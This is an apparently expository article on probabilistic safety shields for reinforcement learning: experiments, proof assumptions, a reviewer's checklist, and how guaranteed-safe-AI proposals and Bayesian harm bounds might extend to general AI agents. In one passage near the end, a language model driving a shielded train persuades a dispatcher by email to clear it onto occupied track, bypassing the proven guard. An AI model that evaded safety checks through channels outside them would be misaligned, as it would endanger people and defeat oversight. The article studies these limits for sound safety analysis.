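Feng and colleagues tested both uses in simulation. They trained all the agents with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. The unshielded agent could take any action. The non-adaptive agent had a shield in the style of Justified Speculative Control, whose bounds never changed. The adaptive agent had the full framework. The first two agents also received the inferred bounds as inputs so that all three had similar information, but only the adaptive shield used the bounds to permit more actions.

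**A train on one hill.** The train starts 1,000 m from a station at 30 m/s, and every second the agent chooses between accelerating and braking at 4 m/s². Stopping within the last 100 m earns 10 points, overshooting loses 10, and taking longer brings a small penalty. Since f may be as high as 3 m/s², braking is guaranteed to slow the train by only 1 m/s², so the non-adaptive shield must allow 450 m to stop from 30 m/s. Training lasted 80,000 steps with a total budget of 10⁻³, compared with 400,000 steps and a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode in the other case studies.

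The train runs on a track with different hills in every episode. The agent also learns when to use its budget, either with an accurate sensor on uneven track or with a poor sensor on even track.

A robot starts up to 20 m from a river and has 50 seconds to get across. The centre of the bridge may lie anywhere along a 20 m stretch of the bank. Using the lamp carries an extra penalty, and the measurements improve as the robot gets closer.

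An intruder aircraft will meet the agent's aircraft in 40 seconds. The agent controls its own vertical acceleration and should keep the required separation while staying as close as possible to its planned altitude.

The table gives the average return (total reward per episode) in a test after training, and the unshielded agent's average number of crashes per run.

| Case study | Return, unshielded | Return, non-adaptive | Return, adaptive | Unshielded crashes in training | Unshielded crashes in testing |
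|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| New tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0 |
| New tracks, poor sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| River | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither shielded agent crashed in any of these runs, but the one with the adaptive shield earned higher returns. On the single hill, adapting recovered about half of the return lost by using the fixed shield instead of no shield. It recovered 79% and 89% of the loss on the new tracks, and nearly all of it in the aircraft study.

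The gain is clearest at the river, which the non-adaptive agent never crosses because its fixed bounds never leave a strip that is certain to be bridge. Its return of −5.0 exactly matches the penalty for waiting 50 steps with the lamp off, at 0.1 per step. The adaptive agent learned to walk to the bank, switch on the lamp, follow the river until it observed the bridge, use some of its budget to locate the bridge, and then cross.

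In the aircraft study, each encounter lasts 40 steps, so training included about 10,000 encounters. The unshielded agent lost separation in about one in ten of them. It did no better after training, when it failed in 25 of about 250 test encounters.

The paper gives the required separation as 500 m in one place and 200 m in another. The proof covers both because it leaves the distance as a symbol, but the crash counts depend on the value used in the simulation. The 200 m figure fits the rest of the specification better. Climbing with an acceleration of 3 m/s² for 40 seconds takes the aircraft up 2,400 m, which is 400 m above the intruder's assumed maximum altitude. With a required separation of 500 m, the invariant would be false at the start unless the shield already had tighter bounds than these.

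Letting the agent decide when to spend its budget worked well, though not quite as well as Feng and colleagues suggest. With the poor sensor, the learned policy scored 9.1, ahead of fixed policies that averaged the available readings every 20 steps (8.7) or every step (6.4). With the accurate sensor, averaging at every step scored 9.6 and the learned policy 9.1, so it came close to the best fixed policy without matching it. The returns also contain a small bonus for unspent budget, so they don't measure travel time alone. (The aircraft returns similarly include a bonus for establishing that an intruder is compliant.)

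The shield added 14.3% to training time on the single hill and between 2.5% and 7.2% in the other studies. The overhead was 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step in unoptimised Python, for control cycles of one second. Computing the bounds took most of that time. Checking the command is fast because the monitor and fallback together contain only 84 to 180 symbols and operators.

### Budgets that are too large

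Feng and colleagues also raised and lowered the safety budget. The table below gives the results for the train on new tracks with a poor sensor. The last column multiplies the budget by 4,000, the number of episodes in a training run if every episode lasts its full 100 steps.

| Budget per episode | Return | Crashes per training run | Average number of crashes the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
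| 10⁻¹ | 10.2 | 124.0 | 400 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.4 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 | 0 | 0.000004 |

With a budget of 10⁻¹, the shielded train crashed at least as often as the unshielded one. The theorem allows this, since that budget permits a crash in every tenth episode. The crashes show that the budget limits the shield's protection in practice. Lowering the budget to 10⁻⁵ eliminated the crashes and reduced return by 0.8 points, and lowering it further to 10⁻⁹ reduced return by another 0.8.

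On the single hill, by contrast, the train didn't crash even with a total budget of 1, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The fixed inference policy there spreads its budget over 80,000 steps, so the first update, after 20 steps, gets 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.27 m/s², while the average of 20 readings is typically off by only 0.04 m/s². A bound this loose is almost never wrong, regardless of the budget. A large budget is therefore dangerous only if the inference method can use it to produce tight bounds.

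### What the tests can confirm

For each setting of the train on new tracks, three runs of 4,000 episodes make about 12,000 training episodes, or somewhat more if many ended early. None ended in a crash. How strong is this evidence?

The formula for sampled environments applies here too. At 95% confidence, n episodes without a crash support a risk per episode below about 3/n, which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for 12,000 episodes. (The calculation treats the episodes as alike, although the agent changes as it learns.)

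The claimed risk is 10⁻⁷, which is 2,500 times smaller. That figure rests on the theorem, since the experiment could hardly have detected a risk much higher than claimed. If the true risk were 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the budget, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing no crashes in 12,000 episodes. Testing the claim directly would take 30 million episodes without a crash. At the reported four to six hours per run of 400,000 steps, that would take three to five years on one machine.

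For a whole training run of 4,000 episodes, the theorem limits the probability of any crash to 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,500.

The tests are still useful because they show that the software has no gross error, such as a reversed sign in the monitor. The unshielded agent's crashes show that the tasks are dangerous enough for an absence of crashes to be evidence that the shield works. Only an experiment can show how much the adaptive shield gains, because the theorem does not cover returns. But the simulators were built from the same equations as the shields, so even 30 million episodes would not show that the equations describe a real train.

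### Shields that learn the model

Feng and colleagues' agents start with equations of motion with a few unknown quantities. Other recent shields start with less. Kwon and colleagues' shield predicts the next state with pre-trained neural networks, so it needs no equations, but it does need a large set of recorded movements. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses finite-state models whose probabilities are unknown, and estimates them from a simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does not need a simulator that can start in any chosen state, and estimates the probabilities while the agent learns its task.

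| Shield | Known beforehand | Guarantee | During learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Equations with unknown quantities, limits on those quantities, noise distribution | Safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε | Holds from the first step |
| Kwon and colleagues | Pre-trained predictor, a formula for what counts as unsafe | Limit on the long-run rate of unsafe steps, if prediction errors are calibrated and safe actions are available | Can apply to any shielded policy, but not to the collection of the pre-training data |
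| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Simulator, and either the possible transitions or the smallest probability of any transition | Violation probability below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence in the experiments | Holds once the simulator has supplied the data |
| Brorholt and colleagues | States and possible transitions | None for the complete method | None, since random exploration ignores the shield |

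No experiment compares all four on the same task, so their results can't be ranked against one another.

Kwon and colleagues pre-trained their predictor on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. They trained two kinds of simulated robot on four tasks, such as reaching a goal between obstacles, while gravity, mass, friction and two other properties varied from episode to episode. The final tests used values outside the training range and more obstacles. Their combined method, which also penalises risky behaviour during training, balanced return and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true values of the hidden properties. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute with the combined method.

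Their shield samples several actions from the agent's policy and keeps those whose predicted outcome is safe by a margin. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the best score, which may still be unsafe. This is the gap that the availability obligation closes for the train. Kwon and colleagues' bound reflects it, since the rate of unsafe steps is at most

```
δ + ε̄(1 − δ)
```

where δ is the rate of failed predictions and ε̄ accounts for steps without a safe choice. With their δ of 2% and an ε̄ of 5%, the bound is 6.9%. In the worst case ε̄ is 1, and then the bound allows every step to be unsafe.

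### Risk that adds up along the way

Absolute safety is often impossible in a probabilistic model, because every action may have some small chance of leading to a bad state. Shields therefore usually block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that such shields give no overall safety guarantee, because they judge each action separately. With a 5% threshold, for example, a shield could permit ten actions in a row that each carry a 4% risk, for a total risk of about 34%.

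Remembering the past helps, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room has one harmless action and one that certainly ends in disaster, and the permitted risk is 50%. A robot that takes the disastrous action in only one room, whichever it is, stays within the limit. A shield that never interferes with such robots must allow the disastrous action in each room, so it also allows a robot that takes it in both and always meets disaster. Heck, Macák and colleagues use examples like this one to prove that no shield can be safe and also leave every safe policy alone.

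Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around this by making the agent commit in advance. Their shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of failure it may still allow. With each action, the agent also chooses how to divide the budget among the possible next states. In the two rooms, it can assign 100% to the left and nothing to the right, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. Either reckless robot can therefore go ahead if it chose the matching division before the coin landed.

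For unknown probabilities, the shield applies the same rule to the worst case within learned intervals. Suppose the remaining budget allows a 10% chance of failure, and a shortcut may lead onto a wet floor. The best policy fails 30% of the time on a wet floor and never on a dry one. If the data show only that the chance of a wet floor is between 10% and 40%, the worst case is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, and the shield blocks the shortcut. If more samples narrow the range to between 15% and 30%, the worst case is 9%, and the shield allows the shortcut. Unlike the train's proof, this shield is valid for only one set of intervals, so new data require a new computation.

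Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. The shields met the safety requirement throughout, and as the number of samples grew, their returns approached those of a shield built with the true probabilities. Shields that relied on point estimates often achieved higher returns but frequently violated the requirement when data were scarce. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no valid shield existed.

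Each safety figure came from only 15 evaluation episodes. Fifteen successes in a row support a failure rate below about 18%, so here too the guarantee comes from the mathematics. That guarantee also differs in meaning from Feng and colleagues' 10⁻⁷, because there is up to a 5% chance that the learned intervals miss the true probabilities, and then the promised limit may be wrong for as long as the shield is in use.

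### Blocking what nobody has tried

A cautious shield that learns from the agent's own experience can prevent itself from improving. If it blocks an action because the data are too sparse to show that the action is safe, the agent never tries that action and the shield gets no more data on it. Brorholt and colleagues observed this in practice, so their agent picks a random action in one step out of twenty, even if the shield would block it. In two of their five environments, agents that explored only within the shield missed better routes.

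However, the shield gives no protection in those steps. The rest of the method has no guarantee either. The default intervals shrink quickly but have no proven probability of containing the truth, and the shield does not count risks that the agent has already taken. It is designed to keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%. If no action achieves this, it permits any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

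Brorholt and colleagues repeated each configuration 100 times. The final policies were unsafe in 0% to 4.5% of episodes in four of the five environments, and in 8.3% in the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. Without a shield, the agent failed in 40.1% of episodes in an environment with a safe and a risky road, and in 99.2% in one where it collects rewards near a gravity well. The adaptive shield reduced these figures to 0% and 3.9%. In the gravity well environment, the reward also fell from 30.4 to 8.3, while an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities earned 19.9, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe.

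The results depended heavily on the settings. With a lookahead of 75 steps instead of 100, the agent took the risky road and failed as often as it did without a shield. Recomputing the shield more often didn't always help. In an environment where an ant has to get around a predator, updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the unsafe share from 4.5% to 9.7% and lowered the average reward from 5.3 to −10.7.

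The robot at the river can learn where crossing is safe without taking such risks, because it can use its lamp from dry land.

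## Check what the certificate covers and how it can fail

Neither a proof nor a simulated test can show that the equations describe a real train. Before a railway relies on a parametric safety proof, a reviewer therefore has to judge whether the equations hold on that railway's tracks. More modelling can't settle this because, as Platzer points out, any further model used to justify the first needs justifying too.

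### Is the real train in the family?

Suppose the proof assumes that θ is at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1, but the real train has θ = 0.3 and φ = 0.1. From 20 m/s, full braking slows it at 0.2 m/s², so it needs 1,000 m to stop instead of the 500 m used in the proof. If the controller waits until the last permitted moment to brake, the train passes e at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

This error can't be detected while the train accelerates, because a train in the family with θ = 0.5 on a slight climb would also accelerate at 0.4 m/s² under full power. Under full braking, every train in the family slows by at least 0.4 m/s², so a measured deceleration of 0.2 m/s² reveals the error.

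A model monitor automates this comparison. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes one that checks whether a robot's new sensor values could follow from the previous ones under the model, and stops the robot if they couldn't. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the motors, but can detect wrong physics only through its physical effects. On the train with weak brakes, the monitor would detect the problem only when the train needs 1,000 m to stop and has 500 m left. The train therefore has to test its brakes while it still has well over 1,000 m left.

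The shield of Feng and colleagues checks commands but does not monitor its model. With little extra computation, it could raise an alarm when its upper bound on θ falls below its lower bound. For example, if σ is 0.05 m/s², two readings under commands of −1 and 1 m/s² would typically put the upper bound at about 0.48, below the assumed lower bound of 0.5. When the bounds cross like this, either an assumption is false or a very unlikely error has occurred. The published algorithm keeps the tighter value without comparing the two bounds.

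The other remedy is to widen the family. If the engineers assume only θ ≥ 0.3, a train at 20 m/s needs 1,000 m to brake instead of 500 m. An adaptive shield requires the extra distance only until measurements narrow the bounds. The family can't be widened indefinitely, because θ ≥ 0.1 with φ ≤ 0.1 would leave no guaranteed braking.

### Which constants can anyone test?

In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn that engineers may pick assumptions because they make a controller possible, rather than because they describe the real environment. A reviewer should therefore ask where each constant came from.

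Some constants are easy to check. The proof assumes that the controller runs at least once every T = 1 second, and timestamps show whether it does. If the computer hangs for three seconds just after it approves full acceleration for the known-brakes train with 241 m left, the train reaches 23 m/s and stops 88 m past e. A separate timer can enforce the assumption by applying the brakes whenever a new command is late.

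The Lipschitz constant k is harder to check, because readings can refute it but never confirm it. On the sloping track with F = 0.3 m/s², y = 0.05 and an assumed k of 0.0005, the invariant allows 248 m for stopping from 20 m/s. If the slope changes four times as fast as assumed, f can reach 0.3 after 125 m, and the train needs 263 m to stop. The overrun is only about 15 m because the bound F still holds, and if F were also wrong, nothing would limit the overrun.

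The noisier the sensor, the harder it is to detect that the assumed k is too small. At two points 30 m apart, f may differ by 0.06 m/s², but the assumed k permits a difference of only 0.015. If σ = 0.001 m/s², one reading at each point is enough to show that the difference exceeds this limit. Showing it at five standard deviations takes about 25,000 readings at each point if σ = 1. Raising k to 0.002 would be safe, but the required distance would then be 286 m, the same as if the controller had never measured the slope.

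### What does the noise look like five standard deviations out?

For an error probability of 10⁻⁷, the Gaussian margin is 5.2 standard deviations. Confirming directly, at 95% confidence, that readings exceed this margin with probability at most 10⁻⁷ would require about 30 million readings, with none exceeding it. At one reading per second, that takes nearly a year.

A much smaller sample can look Gaussian even when the sensor's errors are not. Imagine a sensor with σ = 1 m/s² that returns −100 m/s² once in 100,000 readings because of an electrical fault. A sample of 10,000 readings has a 90% chance of containing no glitch. But about one in a thousand batches of 100 readings contains one, and the glitch lowers the batch average by 1 m/s², roughly twice the noise margin of 0.52, so the bound is wrong about 10,000 times as often as declared.

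For an upper bound on f, clipping helps with this fault. The engineer can treat every reading below −5 m/s² as −5. This can only loosen the bound, so the proof obligation remains valid. One glitch then shifts the average by about 0.05. Clipping does not help with many small errors in the same direction.

Such shared errors are a bigger danger, because averaging doesn't remove them. If any two errors have a correlation of just 0.05, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.24 m/s² instead of 0.1, and the probability that the bound is wrong rises from one in ten million to about one in 60. To check for shared errors, an engineer can run the sensor repeatedly over surveyed track and compare the spread of the batch averages with the spread expected if the errors were independent. If the sensor has a constant bias, the engineer can add the largest plausible bias to every bound,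 but more data won't reduce that part of the margin.

Feng and colleagues' language lets the spread of the noise depend on the state, for example on speed, but requires all errors to be independent. The aircraft shield relies heavily on this independence when it combines two compliance tests, each with a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴. If one in a hundred of one test's false positives has a cause that also produces a false positive in the other, both tests are wrong with a probability of about 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the budget for the whole encounter.

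### Do the fixed unknowns drift?

Suppose early measurements correctly place θ between 0.9 and 1.1 and φ below 0.05, so the proof allows 235 m for stopping from 20 m/s. If the brakes then get hot or wear down and θ falls to 0.6, the train may need 364 m. The controller keeps using the old lower bound because the framework replaces a global bound only with a tighter one. New readings would eventually push the upper bound below the old lower bound, if the safety budget still allows new inferences.

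One remedy is to loosen the bounds over time. If engineers can vouch that θ never falls by more than 0.0001 per second, the controller can lower θ⁻ at that rate. The required distance then grows from 235 m to 253 m ten minutes after a measurement, and to 408 m after an hour, so the train has to keep measuring its brakes.

Ageing, however, needs a new proof, because the monotonicity obligation covers only bounds that tighten. A train with exactly 235 m left would fall outside the invariant as soon as θ⁻ dropped. The invariant has to allow in advance for bounds that loosen, as the sloping-track proof does by letting y grow while the train moves.

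Resetting the bounds to their original values causes the same problem when the train is moving, but not when it is stopped. When v = 0, the braking distance is zero for any positive braking rate, so a train waiting at a station stays inside the invariant after a reset. Resetting while stopped therefore handles changes between journeys, but not brakes that fade on a long descent.

### Does the controller know where the train is?

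The theorem requires exact values for position and speed. If a train measures distance by counting wheel turns and its recorded wheel diameter is off by 1%, its calculated position will be off by 100 m after 10 km. If the train is further along than calculated, it can overrun e by 100 m even though every bound on its brakes is correct.

The error shows up as a sudden correction when the train passes a beacon at a known position. With beacons every kilometre, a 1% error never exceeds 10 m, and the guard can subtract that from the remaining distance. This margin fails when the wheels slide, because sliding wheels turn more slowly than the train moves. The controller then underestimates the train's speed and the distance covered during braking, when accuracy matters most.

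### Does any realistic start satisfy the conditions?

A theorem can be true because its conditions are never met. If a typo adds F > B to a list of assumptions that already contains F < B, no track satisfies them, and every proof obligation that relies on them becomes valid. Difficult proofs that suddenly become trivial are a sign of this mistake.

The reviewer should ask for at least one complete set of numbers that satisfies the assumptions, the bounds and the invariant together, which an SMT solver can often find. The reviewer should then compare those numbers with ordinary operation, because they can be mathematically consistent but never occur in practice. If trains enter a 400 m section at 20 m/s and the invariant requires 500 m, the theorem covers none of them. The aircraft study would have the same problem if its required separation were 500 m.

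A valid start doesn't guarantee progress either, as the river robot with the fixed shield showed. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the system can do its job, such as Platzer and Quesel's proof that their trains can reach any point on the track.

### Does the code match the formula?

dL proofs are about formulas over real numbers, and a computer runs machine code with rounded ones. Fulton and Platzer translated their monitors by hand from C into Python, and Feng and colleagues' shields also run in Python, outside the dL proofs. A slip in such code might show only when the shield accepts a command that the proved guard rejects. Replaying recorded journeys through an independent implementation of the guard can reveal such cases, but only for situations in the recordings.

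The reviewer should also compare the guard in the code with the formula the prover accepted, because a printed guard can contain a mistake, as the one for the flat-track adaptive train does.

Verified compilation closes more of the gap. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) compiles a robot's safety monitor with a machine-checked proof that the generated code computes what the original formula prescribes. The monitor compares the distance to an obstacle with a limit that depends on the robot's speed. Rounding could make a distance that is slightly too short look sufficient, so the generated code requires a small extra margin, and about 10⁻¹² m is enough for this robot. Zaliva and colleagues note that a very large margin would also satisfy the proof but might keep the robot from ever moving.

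The monitor is 368 lines of LLVM IR, a language between source code and machine code, while the whole development is about 80,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The guarantee doesn't cover the final translation to machine code, which is left to other projects. Engineers also have to redo the rounding analysis for each application.

VeriPhy, an earlier pipeline that Zaliva and colleagues discuss, starts from a dL proof and uses a verified compiler, with fixed-precision integers instead of floating-point numbers, so it is a closer match for the shields here. For any such toolchain, the reviewer should ask whether a single theorem covers every step. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) notes that the components of another compiler, CertiCoq, have separate proofs, but the proof of the complete chain is still in progress. Even a proof of the complete chain would not catch a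 mistake in the original formula, because the compiled code would preserve it.

### How many journeys does the budget cover?

A fleet of 1,000 trains that each make 20 journeys a day completes 219 million journeys in 30 years. With a risk budget of 10⁻⁷ per journey, the theorem would allow about 22 of those journeys to have a wrong bound, though most of the 22 might not end in an accident.

To keep the total probability below one in a thousand, each journey can contribute only about 4.6 × 10⁻¹². With Gaussian noise and one update per journey, this makes the margins only 31% wider. But the calculation now assumes that the noise is still Gaussian 6.8 standard deviations from the mean, which no realistic test can check. If that assumption is false for one train, it is probably false for every train with the same sensor.

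Software can also break the accounting. If a restart mid-journey restores the full budget, ten restarts allow up to eleven times the intended risk. The system should keep the remaining budget in permanent storage, and the reviewer should add up the amounts in the logs.

### Repairing a specification during operation

Most of these remedies stop the system or make it more cautious. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the shield rewrite its specification when it detects a violation. GR(1) is a restricted logic for finite-state systems. A specification lists assumptions about the environment, along with guarantees that the controller must provide as long as those assumptions hold.

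In the first test, a pump drains a mine. It must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees conflict.

1. A checker notices the violated assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
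3. A synthesis tool checks whether a controller can still provide all the guarantees. If so, it builds a new shield.
4. Otherwise, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could force a failure, and the learner uses it to weaken the guarantees. In the mine, the pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

The agents trained without the violation, and the tests then introduced it. Success means keeping the repaired guarantees throughout an episode.

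| Controller of the mine pump | Success in training | Success after the violation | Reward after the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed, from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with a repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The first row shows how completely a controller synthesized to be correct can fail when one assumption breaks. The repairing shield's 100% comes from about 200 test episodes, which support a failure rate below roughly 1.5%.

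The second test was the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must never run out of oxygen. Once 48 units of oxygen remained, the supply began to fall by two units per step instead of one. The fixed shield's success rate dropped from 100% to 0%. The repairing shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every test by dropping two of the rescue goals.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the observed violation and that some controller can satisfy it. There is no guarantee between the violation and the repair. This gap matters little in a simulation that pauses during the repair, but a train at 20 m/s covers 60 m during a three-second repair. The train could brake in the meantime if the violated assumption does not concern the brakes.

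The repair can also come too late. Georgescu and colleagues state that the current situation always lies within the region that the new shield can keep safe, but this doesn't seem to follow from the properties they prove. In their model, the submarine can be 92 units deep and rises four units per step, so it needs at most 23 steps to surface. Its 48 units of oxygen last 24 steps if the supply falls by two units per step, but only 16 if it falls by three. In that case, a submarine at the greatest depth would run out 28 units below the surface. This could happen even if a new specification fit everything observed and was achievable from a fresh start.

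A repair may also weaken a system's guarantees more than necessary. In the 2026 follow-up, Georgescu and colleagues describe a circuit that grants two devices access to a shared data bus, on the assumption that nobody ever locks the bus. When someone locked it, an earlier repair method dropped the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Assuming instead that the bus always unlocks eventually would have preserved every rule. Their method searches for such alternatives, and in their case studies it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees. But seeing the bus locked once is no evidence that it will unlock, and no finite record can refute the new assumption, because the bus could still unlock later, so a person still has to decide whether the assumption is credible.

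### Failures outside the assumptions

The mine pump, the quadrotor near the fan and the cruise control with a single-model shield all failed in experiments. WPA2, the security protocol for wireless networks, is a well-known case from practice. Researchers had proved central security properties of the handshake that two devices use to agree on an encryption key. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using, which weakened the encryption. The proofs were correct and the key remained secret, but the proofs did not cover when a device installs the key.

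### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the real system in the family? | Tests in the conditions that matter, such as full braking | Bounds that cross, or motion the model can't explain |
| Where does each constant come from? | Drawings, physical limits, timing logs | A value chosen because the proof needed it |
| Does the noise behave as declared? | Long recordings against a known reference | Rare glitches, or batch averages that vary too much |
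| Do the unknowns stay fixed? | Repeated measurements over time, with a proof for any ageing of bounds | Old bounds that exclude new readings |
| How accurate is the measured state? | Error limits, and a guard that allows for them | Jumps at beacons |
| Does the theorem apply to a useful system? | A realistic start that meets every condition, and evidence of progress | Proofs that suddenly become trivial, or a machine that never moves |
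| Does the code match the proof? | A verified toolchain, or replays through a second implementation | Hand-translated formulas |
| What total risk does the budget allow? | The sum over all machines and years, including restarts | A figure quoted only per journey |
| What happens when an assumption fails? | A fallback that doesn't depend on that assumption | A repair that takes longer than the system can wait |

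## Decide whether the method fits a general AI system

The trains, the river robot and the aircraft each have a few physical unknowns, and their safety conditions can each be written in one line. An AI agent that writes code, sends messages and spends money affects people and institutions, and nobody has equations that predict their behavior the way equations of motion predict a train's.

A shield can still constrain such an agent, because the shield's proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its commands. If a language model drove the adaptive train, the train would still stop before e. But the theorem covers only what the model does through the throttle and brakes. If the model can also send email, it might persuade a dispatcher to clear the train onto an occupied stretch of track. That would move e, and the train would collide without ever violating its guard. The proof would have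 to model the dispatcher to cover the email as well.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with guarantees of this wider kind. The scheme needs a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In the train example, the world model is the plant with its assumptions, the specification is the condition x ≤ e, and the verifier is the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

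| Ingredient | Adaptive train | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| World model | One equation with two unknown numbers | People, software, markets and biology, as far as the agent can affect them |
| Safety condition | x ≤ e | A definition of harm |
| Current state | Measured position and speed | Whatever the agent's inputs reveal |
| Fallback action | Full braking | Depends on the task |
| Source of bounds | Acceleration readings | Evidence about how people and institutions respond |

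Switching the software off, the obvious fallback, is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so they ask for a separate backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state.

They also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where an exact description isn't feasible, the model should allow more than can really happen, as the sloping-track model does when it lets f rise by k per metre.

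### A model that carries two kinds of uncertainty

In the formal definition, a world model is a function

```
m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
```

S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(O × S) contains all the probability distributions over the next observation and state, and P(…) contains all sets of such distributions. For each state and action, the model returns a set of distributions instead of a single one. This lets it represent both chances that somebody can estimate, through the individual distributions, and uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability, through the set. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty.

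Suppose a household robot carries boiling water along a corridor. Its sensor misses a nearby person with probability 0.001, whatever the person is doing, and a collision happens only if the sensor misses someone who then steps into the robot's path. If the designer guesses that people do this 5% of the time, the risk is 0.00005. If the designer makes no assumption about how often people do this, the worst-case risk is 0.001. That bound is twenty times as high, but it holds however people behave.

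Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in this way. The world model lists a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification for every combination of them. This is the quantifier "for every p in K" again, with human behaviours in place of braking rates, so it asks for a proof over a family of models. (Their definition also permits a single world model, or a probability distribution over several, in which case the guarantee may concern only the average.)

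It is hard to decide which behaviours the class should include. If it includes a person grabbing the kettle and pouring it over themselves, no robot that delivers boiling water is safe. Similarly, some conceivable reader would misuse nearly any answer a chatbot gives to a chemistry question. With a class that wide, no useful action passes the guard, as with a train whose brakes might not overcome the gradient. But if the class leaves out behaviours that do occur, the certificate doesn't apply when they happen.

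Small modelling errors also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 10,000 steps is only about 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it may continue, which keeps n small.

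### The cautious Bayesian bound

Hard limits on human behaviour are difficult to justify, so one might weigh theories by the evidence instead. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a guarantee for this approach. The system keeps a list of theories, each of which assigns a probability to every possible series of observations, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each theory as data arrive. Each theory also predicts the chance that a proposed action would cause harm.

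Averaging these predictions is risky, because the true theory may be in a minority that predicts disaster. The system therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that the data still support:

1. Sort the theories from most to least probable, given the data so far.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Take the highest chance of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.
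4. Block the action if this figure exceeds a chosen limit.

The main result is that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability (its probability before any data), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

```
true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept
```

at every time step and for every proposed action. The data need not be independent.

The proof uses the gambler's argument behind confidence sequences. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. On average, W never rises as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The true theory's probability therefore stays above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the true theory is always among those kept, because δ times its prior is more than α and the combined probability in step 2 is never more than 1. The highest prediction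 among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true theory's.

Here is an example with four theories that each started at 25%.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Combined with those above | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 99% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 100% | 90% |

The average prediction is 2.8%, so a system with a limit of 5% would allow the action if it used the average. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps A, B and C, and the bound is 20%, so the system blocks the action. But since every prior is 0.25, this α gives just under 80% confidence. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.0025, so the rule also keeps D and the bound rises to 90%.

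### What the Bayesian bound assumes

The true theory has to be on the list with a prior above zero, and anyone choosing α needs a lower limit on that prior. The list must also be countable, which means the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The method therefore can't handle the train's θ directly, because a prior spread smoothly over an interval gives each exact value a probability of zero. Cutting the interval into discrete values leads to the same problem as Fulton and Platzer's list, which fails when the true value lies between two entries.

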